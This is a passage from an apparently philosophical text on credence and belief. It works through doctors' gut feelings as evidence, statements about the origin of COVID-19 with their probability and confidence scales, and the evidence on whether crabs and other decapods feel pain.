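odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

For a child in this group, the calculation goes like this:

1. Before we take the gut feeling into account, the risk is 6 in 3,369, or about 0.2 per cent. The odds are 6 to 3,363, or about 1 to 560.
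2. Multiplying by 25.5 gives odds of 25.5 to 560, or about 1 to 22.
3. Odds of 1 to 22 are a probability of 1 in 23, or about 4 per cent.

The table gives the same answer, since 2 of the 46 children who prompted a gut feeling were seriously ill. Unlike the table, the rule also works for children with a different starting risk. Suppose an outbreak of meningitis had raised the risk to 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49. If the doctor's gut feelings were as reliable as before, a gut feeling would raise the risk to about 34 per cent.

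The *absence* of a gut feeling is much weaker evidence. It lowers the risk only from about 0.18 to 0.12 per cent, because the doctors had no gut feeling about most of the children they misjudged.

All these figures depend on just two children, so they are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 7.9 to 82. With the same starting risk, that would put the risk of serious illness after a gut feeling between about 1.4 and 13 per cent. Even at 13 per cent, the child probably isn't seriously ill.

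### When to act

Suppose the doctor is deciding whether to ask a hospital paediatrician to see the child. If the child has a serious infection, this does an amount of good B. If not, it does an amount of harm H, since the family has a frightening evening and the child may have a needless blood test. If the probability of a serious infection is p, the expected value of acting is

p × B − (1 − p) × H.

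This is above zero when p is greater than H/(B + H). Suppose catching an infection does 100 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. Then B = 100 and H = 1, and the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The child's risk was below that threshold before the gut feeling and is above it afterward. The doctor should therefore act on the feeling, even though 22 out of 23 such feelings are false alarms.

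Nobody can say exactly how many false alarms catching one infection is worth, but the doctor needs only a rough figure. When she has a gut feeling, the odds of a serious infection are 1 to 22, so acting is worthwhile if B is more than 22 times H. When she has none, the odds are 4 to 3,319, so B would have to be more than about 830 times H. If B is anywhere between those two figures, such as 100 times H, she should act on her gut feelings and send the other children home.

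B is the difference that acting *now* would make. It is small for mild pneumonia if the parents would bring the child back the next morning and she would recover just as well. It is very large for meningitis, which can kill within hours.

H depends on what the doctor does. A night in hospital might do 10 times as much harm as a second opinion. If B is still 100, the threshold for admitting the child is 10/110, or about 9 per cent, so a risk of 4 per cent isn't enough. Van den Bruel and colleagues likewise don't recommend that inexperienced doctors refer every child they have a gut feeling about, which could fill emergency departments with healthy children. They say a gut feeling should always lead to a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague, and careful instructions to the parents in case the child gets worse.

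### Acting without believing

The formula H/(B + H) has the same form as W/(R + W), the threshold for belief derived from the values of true and false beliefs. But R and W measure how good it is to be right and how bad it is to be wrong, while B and H measure effects on the child and her family. If a paediatrician opened a clinic next door, a second opinion would be less trouble, so H and the threshold for acting would both fall. But the child would be no more likely to be ill, and the doctor would have no more reason to believe that she was.

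The threshold for acting also depends on the action. At 4 per cent, the doctor should get a second opinion but shouldn't admit the child. If each threshold for acting were also a threshold for belief, she would have to both believe and not believe that the child was seriously ill.

In fact, she shouldn't believe it. Even if a belief can be just a best guess, her best guess is that the child has nothing serious. She can honestly tell the parents, "I don't think it's anything serious, but I'd like a colleague to have a look."

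It is less clear whether the doctor still believes that the child is *not* seriously ill. Her credence in that is about 0.96, which is enough for belief under the Lockean thesis with a threshold of 0.8. But if believing something means being disposed to rely on it, as Williamson holds, her request for a second opinion is evidence that she doesn't believe it. A Lockean could compare her to the surgeon who checks the chart while still believing that she has to amputate the right arm. But the surgeon checks every patient's chart, while the doctor is checking because she has a doubt about this particular child. It seems more natural to say that her hunch has led her to suspend judgment.

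### Whether the feeling adds anything

Studies elsewhere have found gut feelings less informative. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (2018), Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues studied 8,394 children in England with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians reported a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20 per cent of cases, compared with about 3 per cent in the whole Flemish study. Within 30 days, hospitals admitted 1.8 per cent of the children who had prompted a gut feeling and 0.7 per cent of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9. Once the researchers adjusted for signs such as wheezing, the gut feeling no longer predicted admission.

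If a doctor hears a wheeze and raises her estimate of the risk, she shouldn't raise it again because of a bad feeling that the wheeze caused. The feeling is further evidence only if, among children who wheeze, doctors have it more often about those who are seriously ill. The Flemish figures partly allow for this, since they cover children doctors had already examined and judged not to be seriously ill. Turnbull and colleagues also looked at gut feelings about children who didn't seem very ill and again found no clear link with admission. Their estimate was imprecise, but it makes an effect as large as the one in Flanders unlikely.

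In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (2019), Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues studied 162 feverish children in a hospital emergency department in Riga. A doctor's gut feeling had a likelihood ratio of 3.1 for serious bacterial infection, with 4.9 for qualified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees. Of the 42 children who prompted a gut feeling, 23, or 55 per cent, had such an infection. The feeling was weaker evidence than in Flanders, but 28 per cent of all the children in the Riga study had a serious bacterial infection. A doctor in Riga who had the feeling could therefore reasonably guess that the child was seriously ill, though a doctor in Flanders could not, despite having much stronger evidence. But many of the feelings in Riga were hardly hunches, because in 21 of the 23 correct cases the doctor had also noted a recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness or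 fast breathing.

The results for cancer are similar. Yao, Kaneko and colleagues (2023), in *Gut feeling for the diagnosis of cancer in general practice*, pooled four studies of adults who had seen a GP about symptoms. GPs had a gut feeling about 40 per cent of the patients with cancer and 15 per cent of those without it, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.7. None of the studies met all the reviewers' quality standards.

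For cancer, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends urgent investigation when the probability reaches 3 per cent. According to Yao and colleagues, a gut feeling is enough to reach that threshold if more than 1.15 per cent of patients with symptoms have cancer. At exactly 3 per cent, 97 of every 100 patients referred don't have cancer. By the formula, the threshold makes sense if catching a cancer does about 32 times as much good as a needless referral does harm.

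### Hunches in the laboratory

A feeling that something is wrong can be evidence even when the person has no idea what is wrong. A hunch is evidence for a proposition whenever someone is more likely to have it if the proposition is true than if it is false. A good track record can show this, as it did for the security guard who couldn't explain his feelings about customers. Compiling such a record requires finding out which hunches were right, which is possible for infections but not for questions such as whether crabs feel pain.

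Psychologists have found vague hunches of this kind in experiments with words. In a well-known test of creativity, people have to find a word that goes with three others. For "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese". For "dive", "light" and "rocket", it is "sky", which few people find quickly. Bowers and colleagues (1990) gave people some sets that had an answer and some that didn't. According to Macmillan's textbook figure *Insightful Solutions Are Really Incremental*, people could reliably tell which sets were solvable even when they couldn't find the answer. A doctor who feels that something is wrong but can't name it is in a similar position.

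A famous card-game experiment seemed to go further, showing that people can choose well before they have even a hunch. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara and colleagues had people draw 100 cards from four decks. Two of the decks paid $100 a card but carried occasional large penalties, so they lost an average of $25 a card. The other two paid $50 a card, with smaller penalties, and gained an average of $25. From time to time, the researchers stopped the game and asked players to say all they knew about it.

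Players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat slightly before drawing from them, while still saying they had no idea what was going on. By about the 50th card, they had a hunch that those decks were riskier, and by about the 80th, most could explain why. Three of the 10 healthy players never could but still chose well, according to The Seattle Times' *Study* (1997).

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than they had said, because someone asked to tell all she knows may leave out anything she isn't sure of. They had 20 players rate each deck, estimate what it paid, and name the one they would choose if they had to stick with it. After only 20 cards, most players' answers favoured one of the two decks that had paid them best so far. Players identified the better decks more reliably than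 they drew from them. Another 20 players answered the open-ended questions from the original study, and their answers followed the same pattern as in that study.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues accepted that the hunch appears earlier than they had thought, but still maintained that emotional signals help people make good decisions. Several patients with damage to the front of the brain had worked out which decks were bad, but they did not sweat before drawing from those decks and kept choosing them.

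Whether or not they are right about emotion, the dispute makes it harder to say who has a hunch. Whether a person can state her grounds may depend on how carefully someone questions her. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could spot infants who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but they couldn't at first say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. New nurses now learn those signs in training.

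Among doctors in Flanders, gut feelings that went beyond the clinical assessment became less common with each year of experience. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually learn to recognise what causes the feeling and include those causes in their ordinary assessment. One of the main causes was a parent saying that this illness was different from any the child had had before, which a doctor can ask about.

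### When to trust a hunch

The nurses' story comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had spent much of his studying its successes among people such as firefighters. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition develops only when the situation contains cues that reliably indicate what is going on and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

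A burning building usually shows signs that it is about to collapse, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. A stock picker has little to learn from, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it. Kahneman and Klein would therefore trust the commander's hunch over the stock picker's.

They warn against judging a hunch by how confident it feels. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

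GPs meet the first condition better than the second. Children with a serious infection do show signs of it, but only about one child in 185 in the Flemish study had one, so a GP gets little practice. She may also never hear what happened to a child she sent home. This could explain why experienced doctors' gut feelings in Flanders were no more accurate than junior doctors'. But GPs' gut feelings about cancer became more predictive with experience and familiarity with the patient, according to a Primary Care Notebook summary of *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020).

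Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. To check, he felt the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

Antibiotics may mislead doctors in a milder way. In the English study, clinicians prescribed them to 82 per cent of the children they had a gut feeling about and 26 per cent of the others. Most children with coughs get better anyway, but a doctor who prescribes antibiotics on a hunch and then sees the child recover may conclude that she was right to worry.

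### Clifford's shipowner

The mathematician William Clifford argued in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Yet he also held that it is often "our duty to act upon probabilities" when the evidence doesn't justify belief, because acting can produce the evidence we lack. That reason fits a doctor who orders a blood test, but it isn't her only reason to act. If she thought the child might have meningitis, she should give antibiotics at once, even if that made it harder to find out later whether she was right.

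Clifford's best-known example is a shipowner who ignores a suspicion. He is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that it is old and has often needed repairs, and he worries that it may not be seaworthy. But an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence, and talks himself into a "sincere and comfortable conviction" that it is safe. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance. Clifford says the owner is guilty of the passengers' deaths and would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

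The shipowner did not need to believe that the ship would sink. Even if his evidence supported a credence of only 0.05, he should have had her inspected, because the expense of an inspection is small compared with the loss of everyone on board. The formula gives this result only if B includes those lives. If he counted only his own money, and the insurance covered the ship, B would be close to zero and the threshold close to 1, so he would never have had a reason to inspect her.

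Clifford considers the objection that the shipowner was at fault for what he did, not for what he believed, since he could have been certain that the ship was sound and still had it examined. Clifford agrees that the shipowner had a duty to have it examined even if he was certain, but doubts that someone who is already convinced, or wants to be, can investigate as fairly as someone who is in doubt. The same could be true of a doctor who has talked herself out of a bad feeling. She may examine the child again because the guidelines require it, but she is more likely to overlook slightly fast breathing if she has already decided that the child has a virus.

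## The origin of COVID-19: saying how sure you are

Nobody has yet established whether the virus that causes COVID-19 first reached people from an animal or through an accident connected with a laboratory. The first known cluster of cases appeared in December 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city with live-animal markets and an institute that studied bat coronaviruses. Many official bodies have given a view, and some have also said how sure they are, using two measures. One is how probable they think an answer is. The other is analytic confidence, which is how good they think the basis for that judgment is.

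### What the official bodies concluded

In 2021, US intelligence agencies reviewed the origin of COVID-19 for President Biden. According to their *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, they all found both an animal origin and a laboratory accident plausible but disagreed about which was more likely. Analysts who favoured an animal origin noted that earlier coronavirus outbreaks had started that way, and that far more hunters, farmers and merchants than researchers have contact with wild animals. Those who favoured a laboratory accident stressed that the Wuhan Institute of Virology did risky work without always taking adequate precautions, and that the first recorded clusters were all in Wuhan.

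Some agencies later changed their minds. Fortune (2023) reported that the Energy Department had moved from undecided to favouring a laboratory. Scientific American's *Lab-Leak Intelligence Reports Aren't Scientific Conclusions* identifies the FBI as the one agency that favoured a laboratory in 2021, but reports that the Energy Department first favoured an animal origin. The totals fit Fortune's account better, because the number of undecided agencies fell from three to two between the 2021 assessment and a report by the office that oversees the agencies, ODNI (2023), while the number favouring animals stayed at four.

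The CIA was still undecided in 2023. In an assessment made public in January 2025, it judged a laboratory origin more likely, based on a new analysis of existing intelligence, according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. Two months later, German newspapers revealed that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had reached a similar conclusion in 2020. Jones (2025), in *COVID pandemic likely unleashed by lab mishap*, puts the BND's estimate of the probability at 80 to 95 per cent, while the BBC's *German spy agency 'believed Covid likely started in lab'* puts it at 80 to 90 per cent.

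The World Health Organization's advisory group on new pathogens leaned the other way in June 2025. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) calls an animal origin the hypothesis best supported by the available scientific data. The group could not properly assess a laboratory accident, because China had not provided staff health records or safety documents from the Wuhan laboratories. Four members asked WHO not to list them as authors, and one of them also resigned. In *COVID's origins*, which *Nature* published in February 2026, 23 of the 27 original members restated the group's view and said that certainty would require more data.

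In June 2026, ODNI released a collection of files on the origin of COVID-19. They include a May 2020 assessment by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which gave the two explanations equal weight, according to The Statesman, an Indian newspaper. ODNI itself was much firmer in 2026. A summary in its *Press Releases 2026* (2026) refers to "the unintentional lab leak that sparked the pandemic" as fact.

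| Body | Date | Origin favoured | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | May 2020, released 2026 | Neither | Equal weight | None reported |
| BND (Germany) | 2020, reported 2025 | Laboratory | 80–95% or 80–90% | None reported |
| Joint WHO–China team | 2021 | Animals | Laboratory leak "extremely unlikely" | None reported |
| US National Intelligence Council and four agencies | 2021 | Animals | "Most likely" | Low |
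| FBI | 2021 | Laboratory | "Most likely" | Moderate |
| Three other US agencies | 2021 | Undecided | None | None |
| US Energy Department | 2023 | Laboratory | "Most likely" | Low |
| CIA | January 2025 | Laboratory | "More likely" than natural | Low |
| WHO advisory group | June 2025 | Animals | None ("best supported") | None (question "inconclusive") |
| ODNI | 2026 | Laboratory | None (stated as fact) | None |

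In the three agencies that were undecided in 2021, some analysts favoured an animal origin, some favoured a laboratory origin and some thought the two equally likely. An agency can therefore have no view even when most of its analysts have a hunch.

### Two scales

US agencies have a standard vocabulary for probability. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives these terms and ranges:

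| Terms | Range |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

"More likely than" isn't on the list. If an animal origin and a laboratory origin are the only serious possibilities, the CIA's statement implies only that it puts the probability of a laboratory origin above 50 per cent. An agency at 52 per cent and one at 48 per cent would barely disagree, yet they would appear on opposite sides of the debate. The published wording does not show whether the US agencies are that close.

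The BND's reported range, in the version that runs from 80 to 95 per cent, coincides with the American band for "very likely". But the width of a band shows only how coarse the vocabulary is, so it tells us nothing about the quality of the BND's evidence. (A range can also represent a person's credence itself, which becomes important with pain in crabs.)

Under the directive, confidence depends on the reasoning and evidence behind a judgment, including the amount and quality of source material and how well the analysts understand the subject. Low confidence in a laboratory origin therefore doesn't mean a low probability of one. To avoid confusing the two, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

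The 2021 assessment does so anyway. It also confuses probability with confidence more seriously by saying that plausible arguments for the opposing hypothesis limited the agencies' confidence. Such arguments are primarily a reason to lower the *probability* an agency gives its own hypothesis. If the agency counts them only against its confidence, that probability will be too high, and if it counts them against both, readers may discount its conclusion twice.

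Confidence was low mainly because the agencies lacked evidence that could separate the two explanations. In June 2021, analysts from across the agencies spent two days checking individual reports against each hypothesis. Most of the reports fitted both, and the analysts judged the rest not credible. Most of the evidence therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Several researchers at the Wuhan institute fell ill in autumn 2019, and some of their symptoms were consistent with COVID-19. But as ODNI pointed out, many diseases could have caused those symptoms, and some of the researchers had symptoms that COVID-19 does not usually produce. If about as many people would have been ill that autumn without a leak, the illnesses should hardly change anyone's credence in a leak.

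Another problem with WHO's phrase "best supported" is that the available evidence may not be a fair sample of all the evidence. The evidence for an animal origin comes largely from published research, while much of the evidence that could confirm or exclude a laboratory accident would be in records that nobody outside China has seen. A reader who wants a probability has to decide how much the missing records matter. If a government would withhold them whether or not there was a leak, their absence is only weak evidence of one. It is stronger evidence if the government would withhold them mainly when it had something to hide.

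### The same 55 per cent

Imagine an outbreak in a town with a virus laboratory and a mink farm. Nora and Paul each have a credence of 0.55 that the virus came from the laboratory and 0.45 that it came from the farm. Nora has read two newspaper articles. Paul has spent a year with the records of both places and found strong, almost equally balanced evidence for each source. Nora holds her credence of 0.55 with low confidence, and Paul holds his with high confidence.

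An inspector now searches the laboratory's freezers for a close relative of the virus. Nora thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of finding one if the virus leaked and a 10 per cent chance if it came from the farm. Her calculation goes like this:

1. The probability that the virus leaked *and* the inspector finds a relative is 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44.
2. The probability that it came from the farm *and* the inspector finds a relative is 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045.
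3. If the inspector finds one, Nora's credence in a leak should rise to 0.44/(0.44 + 0.045), or about 0.91.
4. If the inspector finds nothing, the same method gives 0.11/(0.11 + 0.405), or about 0.21.

Paul already knows that an earlier search turned up a relative, and he has weighed this against the evidence from the farm. He expects the inspector to find it again whether or not there was a leak. If she does, his credence stays at about 55 per cent. If she finds nothing, he has to ask whether the first search went wrong. Even a well-founded credence can move when the news is surprising enough.

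Nora and Paul start with the same odds, but Nora learns a great deal from the search and Paul almost nothing, because the likelihood ratio depends on what a person already knows. Nora's low confidence is not itself a reason to give new evidence more weight, since Bayes' rule has no term for confidence. If a wholly new piece of evidence had the same ratio for both of them, it would move them by the same amount.

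If the town has to close either the laboratory or the farm today, Nora and Paul should give the same advice. But if the town can wait a week for the inspector, Nora has much more reason to wait, because her confidence is low and there is still time to learn more.

President Obama faced a choice of this kind in 2011, when he had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might have been hiding. His advisers' estimates that bin Laden was there ranged from about 40 to 95 per cent. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, gave 60 per cent and said that the circumstantial case for Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction had been stronger. Obama concluded that the odds were about even. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser examine how the advisers dealt with this disagreement. A spread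 of estimates isn't a reason to settle on 50 per cent, since the average of 40, 60 and 95 is 65. But it does suggest that more information could change the estimate, which is relevant to deciding whether to wait. Bin Laden was in the compound, but that doesn't show that 95 per cent was the right estimate given the evidence available beforehand.

Analytic confidence may be necessary for reasonable belief, but even together with a high probability it doesn't seem to be enough. If it were what separated belief from suspicion, the mechanic would believe that the pump was faulty once her credence was both high enough and well founded. That fits Nora, who would be rash to believe anything after two newspaper articles, but it doesn't fit the lottery. You know exactly how many tickets there are, so your credence of 0.99 that yours will lose is as well founded as any credence could be, and many people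 are still reluctant to say they believe it will lose.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

Sherman Kent, a historian who ran the CIA's office for national estimates, discovered by accident that people could agree on a probability phrase and mean very different odds by it, as he recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, his office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

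Kent gave each word a fixed range, much as Directive 203 does, but readers may not know the ranges or may ignore them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also defines its terms. For example, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent. For *Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people to interpret sentences from the panel's reports. Their answers tended to be closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the range next to the word helped. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu and colleagues, 2014), which covered 24 countries and 17 languages, found the same pattern.

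Wintle and colleagues tested the American intelligence scale in *Verbal probabilities* (2019), an online experiment with 924 people. With no guidance, 32 per cent of interpretations matched the directive's ranges. When the range appeared in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", the figure rose to 66 per cent. Putting the same numbers in a table one click away, or in a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, made little difference. Numbers in the text worked better than a glossary, but a third of interpretations still did not match the range printed beside the word.

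The confidence scale is also easy to misread. In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (2023), Irwin and Mandel ran two experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts. The stated confidence level mostly changed where participants placed their probability estimate. If they had understood confidence as the directive intends, low confidence would have widened the range of probabilities they considered reasonable. Analysts made this mistake too. So a reader who learns that the CIA has "low confidence" in a laboratory origin may well conclude that the CIA thinks such an origin is improbable, which is the opposite of what the agency said.

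News reports can make a judgement sound stronger than it was. The CIA called a laboratory origin "more likely than" a natural one. CBS News wrote "most likely" in its headline, and Jones wrote that the agency thought the virus "likely" came from a laboratory. Both paraphrases are natural, and both reports mention the CIA's low confidence. But "likely" starts at 55 per cent on the agencies' own scale, and many readers take it to mean much more than that.

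### Whether numbers claim too much

Many analysts have resisted using numbers because "55 per cent" sounds like a measurement. Nobody measured the probability of a laboratory leak, and an analyst who writes 55 may be unable to say why she didn't write 50 or 60. They argue that using a vague word is more honest because it is no more exact than the evidence.

If the detail in people's numerical forecasts is spurious, making the forecasts vaguer should not make them less accurate. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament about world politics. Replacing each number with the midpoint of a broad band, such as those for the words in Directive 203, made the forecasts less accurate on average. The loss did not come only from extreme probabilities or questions about the near future. The forecasters'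 numbers therefore contained information that the words would have left out.

This result applies only partly to COVID-19. Forecasters in a tournament learn how their predictions turned out and can adjust, but agencies have had no such feedback on the origin of the pandemic and may never get any. An analyst whose 55 per cent forecasts have come true about 55 per cent of the time has some reason to trust her 55 per cent estimate here, but her success in forecasting elections or troop movements may not extend to virology.

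The objection is also that an official who sees "65 per cent" might act too boldly because the estimate looks scientific. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions, with the probabilities in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering more information. But when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those whose estimates were already poor. The results therefore give more reason to worry about how numbers affect the analysts who produce them than the officials who read them.

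A speaker can also say what a number is based on. "About 55 per cent, but we haven't seen the laboratory's records, and they could take us above 90 or below 25" is longer than "likely, with low confidence", but it is harder to misread and shows what evidence would change the speaker's mind.

### Suspecting aloud

Few people give percentages in conversation. They say "I think", "I believe" or "I suspect", and these phrases serve some of the purposes of both official scales. Clarke's point that "I think" is often a hedge applies to all three. In *Parenthetical Verbs* (1952), the philosopher J. O. Urmson had already described how such verbs work. If the mechanic says "It's the fuel pump, I suspect", she is talking about the car and using "I suspect" to tell the owner how far to rely on what she says.

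A plain statement commits her to more than a hedged one. If she says "It's the pump", the owner can ask "How do you know?" If she says "I suspect it's the pump", that question is out of place, though "Why do you suspect that?" is fair. Benton and van Elswyk's *Hedged Assertion* (2020) discusses how a speaker can use a hedge to put a claim forward without presenting herself as knowing it. The hedge makes her less open to criticism if the wiring turns out to be at fault, but she is still committed to some extent. It would be absurd for her to say "I suspect it's the pump, and it can't possibly be the pump".

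The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed another absurdity, in sentences such as "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining". Both halves could be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it, but *saying* them together is absurd. The usual explanation is that by stating that it is raining, the speaker presents herself as believing it, or even as knowing it, and then immediately denies that she believes it.

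"I suspect it's the pump, but I don't believe it is" doesn't undermine itself in this way. The mechanic states only that she suspects the pump, which presents her as believing that she *suspects* it, and she doesn't go on to deny that. The sentence parallel to Moore's is "I suspect it's the pump, but I don't believe I suspect it", which does sound absurd. The explanation also implies that her remark will sound worse if she moves the hedge. "It's the pump, I suspect, but I don't believe it is" is stranger than the original because she now puts forward the claim that it's the pump.

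This shows only that the mechanic doesn't contradict herself in Moore's way. Her remark could still be inconsistent for another reason. For instance, if "believe" is a weak word, suspecting something may already involve believing it.

Philosophers also disagree about how confident a speaker must be to make a plain statement. Mandelkern and Dorst argue in *Assertion Is Weak* (2022) that the basic rule is to say what you believe, and that belief requires little confidence. If they are right, the mechanic could sometimes properly say "It's the pump" when that is only a best guess. The rule still explains why Moore's sentence is absurd, since the speaker says something while denying that she believes it. But the mechanic would have less need to say "I suspect" to avoid overclaiming, and the listener would have to rely more on her own sense of how sure a mechanic can be before opening up the car.

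Experiments with children give some evidence of how strong these verbs sound. In *Mental Terms and the Development of Certainty* (1989), the psychologists Moore, Bryant and Furrow hid sweets in one of two boxes and gave children aged three to eight conflicting hints about which one. From the age of four, the children tended to follow a speaker who said she knew over one who said she thought or guessed. Even the eight-year-olds did not reliably prefer "think" to "guess". The results give a rough order, with "know" clearly at the top, but they don't show what percentage each verb conveys, and the study did not include "suspect" or "believe". Since trained analysts disagreed so widely about "serious possibility", it would be unwise to read a particular credence into the mechanic's choice of verb.

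In everyday English, the CIA could be said to *suspect* a laboratory origin. It leans towards that answer, but it rates its own evidence as weak, considers the other answer plausible and says it will keep looking at new information. The four agencies that favoured an animal origin with low confidence could likewise be said to suspect one. A writer who mentions "the lab leak that sparked the pandemic" goes even further than one who states that a leak happened, because the writer takes the leak for granted while making another point. A writer who mentions "the market where the virus first infected people" does the same with the animal explanation. Anyone who uses either phrase should be able to answer the owner's question, "How do you know?"

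## Pain in crabs: credence where there is no agreed test

A cook about to drop a live crab into boiling water suspects that this will hurt the crab, but he wouldn't say he believes it. Nobody has yet described an observation that everyone would accept as settling whether a crab feels pain, whereas the missing laboratory records from Wuhan might one day settle how the pandemic began.

An animal can detect damage, which biologists call nociception, without feeling anything. A crab that pulls away from heat may be showing only a reflex, like the one that pulls a person's hand off a hot stove. People can report what they feel. Other mammals can't, but they share the neocortex, the part of the human brain most closely linked to experience. Crabs can't report what they feel, and they have no neocortex. That doesn't show that crabs feel nothing, since different structures can serve the same function.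 An octopus, for example, can see with an eye built differently from ours.

### Eight criteria

The British government commissioned a review of the evidence from a team at the London School of Economics (LSE) led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies. Cephalopods include octopuses and squid, and decapods include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. The team asked whether these animals are sentient, which means that they have feelings such as pain or pleasure. They set out eight criteria and graded how confident they were that each group of animals met them:

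| Criterion | True crabs | Clawed lobsters and crayfish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Has nociceptors | High | High |
| 2. Has brain regions that combine information from several senses | Very high | Very high |
| 3. Has nerve pathways linking the nociceptors to those regions | Low | Low |
| 4. Responds differently to harm under painkillers, anaesthetics or similar chemicals of its own | Very high | Very high |
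| 5. Weighs a threat against a possible reward | Low | Low |
| 6. Protects an injury flexibly, for example by rubbing or guarding it | Very high | Low |
| 7. Learns to associate harm with something else, or learns new ways to avoid it | High | Medium |
| 8. Values painkillers or anaesthetics when injured | Very low | Very low |

These grades, like an intelligence agency's analytic confidence, reflect the quality of the evidence, so an animal with a low grade may still meet the criterion. Birch and colleagues were never highly confident that any of the animals failed a criterion.

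To reach an overall verdict, Birch and colleagues counted the criteria graded high or very high. Seven or eight amount to "very strong evidence" of sentience, five or six to "strong evidence" and three or four to "substantial evidence". True crabs have five, clawed lobsters have three and octopuses have seven. As a check on the criteria, they note that laboratory rats would meet all eight, while jellyfish wouldn't convincingly meet any.

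Birch and colleagues decided against giving each criterion a numerical weight because the weights would be partly arbitrary. But simply counting the criteria an animal meets gives them all equal weight, and they say the criteria are not equally important. An animal with no feelings could easily have nociceptors, whereas they find the eighth criterion compelling on its own. They therefore treat the count as a rule of thumb. The count may also include some evidence twice, since two of the criteria concern painkillers and an animal that meets one may be more likely to meet the other.

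Robyn Crook's experiment provides the octopus evidence on the eighth criterion. She injected octopuses with dilute acid and confined them in the chamber they had liked best, and they later avoided it. When she gave them a local anaesthetic in another chamber, they came to prefer that one. Octopuses injected with salt water instead of acid showed no such change. It is hard to see why an animal would seek out an anaesthetic if the injury didn't feel bad. Birch and colleagues found no comparable evidence for any decapod.

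### What later experiments add

Researchers have since filled some of the gaps. *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light* describes an experiment on shore crabs, which are true crabs. The crabs balanced avoiding shocks in a shelter against avoiding bright light outside it, and seemed hesitant to enter a shelter where they had been shocked. This bears on the fifth criterion, for which true crabs had a low grade. A high grade would still leave them in the "strong evidence" band, which covers both five and six criteria.

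In one experiment, prawns groomed an antenna after researchers put an irritant on it. Sceptics complained that nobody had repeated the experiment. *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming* later reported similar results for prawns' eyestalks.

*Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus* (Kasiouras, Rotllant and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish experiment in which Norway lobsters received a ten-second electric shock. All 13 lobsters without drugs flipped their tails, as lobsters do to escape danger. Only 7 of 13 did so after bathing in lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and only 3 of 13 after an injection of aspirin. The drugs didn't make unshocked lobsters less active, so sluggishness probably doesn't explain the drop in tail flips. But no group received an injection without aspirin, so the injection itself may explain part of the aspirin result.

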